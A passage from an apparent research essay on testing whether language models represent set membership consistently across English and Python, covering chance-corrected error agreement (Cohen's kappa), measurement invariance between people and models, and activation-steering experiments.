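An invented example shows why agreement between formats should be scored separately from accuracy. Models A and B each answer 1,000 membership questions in English and the same 1,000 in Python. Both make 30 errors in each format, so both are 97 per cent accurate.

All of Model A's errors come from misreading the questions as asking whether certain letters occur anywhere in the list. For example, it answers that "art" belongs to a set containing Hearts. It gets all 30 questions of this kind wrong in both English and Python. Model B also misses 30 questions in each format, but its errors are scattered, and it misses only one question in both.

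Agreement here means that a model is right in both formats or wrong in both. Two sets of answers that are each 97 per cent correct will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues calculate the expected agreement from the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418

They then correct for it with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

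κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This has the same form as the correction for guessing that Mancoridis and Hitzig used. A value of 1 means the errors fall on exactly the same questions, and 0 means they overlap no more than they would by chance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 970 | 941 |
| Wrong in both formats | 30 | 1 |
| Right in only one format | 0 | 58 |
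| Observed agreement | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| Agreement corrected for chance (κ) | 1.00 | about 0.00 |

Model B's answers agree 94 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Model A's result supports the view that it interprets every question the same way. To find out whether it has a mistaken concept or has misread the questions, researchers could ask it whether "art" is *one of the listed words*. If the errors disappear, its concept was probably sound.

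Model B's result fits both the coherent-core view and the fragmentation view, and repeating the English questions would help to separate them. If the model misses a new random group of 30 questions, κ between the two English runs will be near 0, which would suggest that the errors are slips, as the coherent-core view predicts. If it misses the same 30 again, κ will be 1 between the English runs but still 0 between English and Python. That would mean something stable makes different questions hard in each format, which supports fragmentation.

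Real results will probably fall in between. If 15 of the 30 errors were the same in both formats, κ would be about 0.48. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that when two sets of answers are equally accurate, κ is the share that would have to be copied from one set to the other to produce the overlap, if the rest were independent. A middling value would fit the mixed-mechanism view, especially if the shared errors involved related words and the others did not.

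Kappa is unreliable when errors are rare. With 100 questions and three errors in each format, a single shared error would raise κ from −0.03 to 0.31. If a model made errors in only one format, κ would be 0, and if it made none in either, κ would be undefined. Even with 400 questions, Klein and colleagues found that the range of uncertainty could span 0.2. They recommend estimating this range by recalculating κ on many random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed. In a test of sets, it would be better to sample whole sets, because errors on the same set are not independent.

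A high κ does not prove that a model uses one procedure. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always produce the same result. Likewise, separate procedures for English and Python could contain the same mistake.

### Check that people's and models' scores mean the same thing

A person and a model could both score 90 per cent for different reasons. The person might struggle with nested brackets and the model with reordered lists. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if it works in the same way for different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with an equation for the score on question i:

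Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the hidden trait, such as a person's grasp of sets. The number αᵢ reflects how easy the question is in general, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on the trait, and εᵢ is everything else. For a group g, such as people or models, measurement invariance requires that:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that a person and a model with the same grasp of sets have the same chance of each score. If answers to questions about order depend strongly on grasp of sets in people but mostly on the prompt's format in models, the requirement fails, and the two groups' total scores are not comparable.

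Many personality and attitude questionnaires contain pairs of statements with opposite meanings. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which people who agreed with one kind of statement tended to disagree with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For language models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so the models tended to agree with both. Asking whether Hearts is in a set, and separately whether it is missing from the set, would reveal the same tendency.

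Similar answers to similar questions don't rule the problem out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study of three models whose answers to a personality questionnaire could look internally consistent but lacked the structure found in people's answers.

Researchers could estimate αᵢ and λᵢ separately for many people and many models, then compare the two sets of estimates. Closely related models should not count as independent test-takers, since the two 70B Llama models made many of the same errors. Some researchers consider full invariance too strict, and *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of human values lacks it across countries. If the set test also lacks full invariance, researchers can still compare which parts of the concept cause errors in each group, but they should not rank people and models by total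 score.

### Change the representation in one format

The answers alone can't show whether English and Python questions use the same internal code for membership. Researchers can test this in a model whose internal values they can change:

1. Write pairs of English questions that differ only in whether the word is on the list. Subtract the average activation for absent words from the average for listed words. The result, v, is the supposed code for "is a member".
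2. Give the model new English questions about listed words, and replace the activation h at the end of the prompt with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If the answers switch from "yes" to "no", the model uses something in v.
3. Make the same change, with v still taken from English, when the questions are in French, bullet points or Python. Then try tasks with other kinds of answer, such as counting how many of three words are on the list.
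4. Repeat everything with random changes of the same size, to check that the effect does not come from general disruption.

The code might represent the answer "yes" instead of membership. To check, researchers can ask whether Hearts is missing from a set that contains it, so that the right answer is "no". If the code represents membership, removing it should change the model's answer to "yes", because the model would now treat Hearts as absent, whereas if the code represents "yes", the answer should stay "no".

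Opiełka and colleagues provide a precedent with concepts such as "opposite". They looked for attention heads that represented all seven of their concepts, which they note could miss heads devoted to a single concept, so a search for membership should use membership questions alone. The test should also compare the probabilities of all possible next words after adding codes from different formats, as they did, because two codes that make the right answer equally more likely can still have different side effects, such as making the model switch to French.

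A change based on English might fail in Python because it is too weak or applied in the wrong layer, so researchers should derive a code from each format and test it in all of them. If the code derived from Python changes Python answers and the one derived from English does not, the formats probably use different codes. But a backup mechanism might be hiding the effect of the English-derived code, so researchers should also disable the likely backups.

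The same approach can test a supposed shortcut. If a mechanism that responds to related meanings causes a model to accept Diamonds, disabling the mechanism should remove those errors and leave most other answers unchanged. If the errors remain, something else caused them.

### What each result would mean

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that good theories should be "subjected to grave danger", as Sühr and colleagues note. Supporters of each view should therefore say in advance which results would count against it. This matters most for the mixed-mechanism view, whose supporters would have to name the shortcut and the questions on which it should cause errors. The next table excludes the human results because they affect how much unity understanding requires, not how unified a model's concept is.

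| Result | Fragmentation | Coherent core | Mixed mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors recur within each format but fall on different questions in different formats | Supports | Counts against, unless each format contains a known obstacle | Possible, if each format triggers a different shortcut |
| Errors change at every repetition, and reasoning removes them in all formats | Counts against | Supports | Counts against a stable shortcut |
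| The same errors appear in every format and involve one part of the concept | Counts against | Supports, with a mistaken concept or a misreading | Possible only if one shortcut operates in every format |
| The model handles sets correctly but treats bags as sets, even with reasoning | Supports | Counts against, if the model understood the new definition | Possible, if a habit overrides the new rule |
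| Errors fall where supporters predicted a shortcut would interfere, and disabling it removes them | Counts against, if one general method remains | Possible, if the shortcut only hides that method | Supports |
| Disabling the predicted shortcut leaves the errors unchanged | Little effect | Little effect | Counts against |
| Changing the English code for membership changes answers correctly in every format | Counts against | Supports | Possible, if shortcuts operate alongside the shared code |
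| Each format's code works only in that format, even with backups disabled | Supports | Counts against | Counts against a shared general method |
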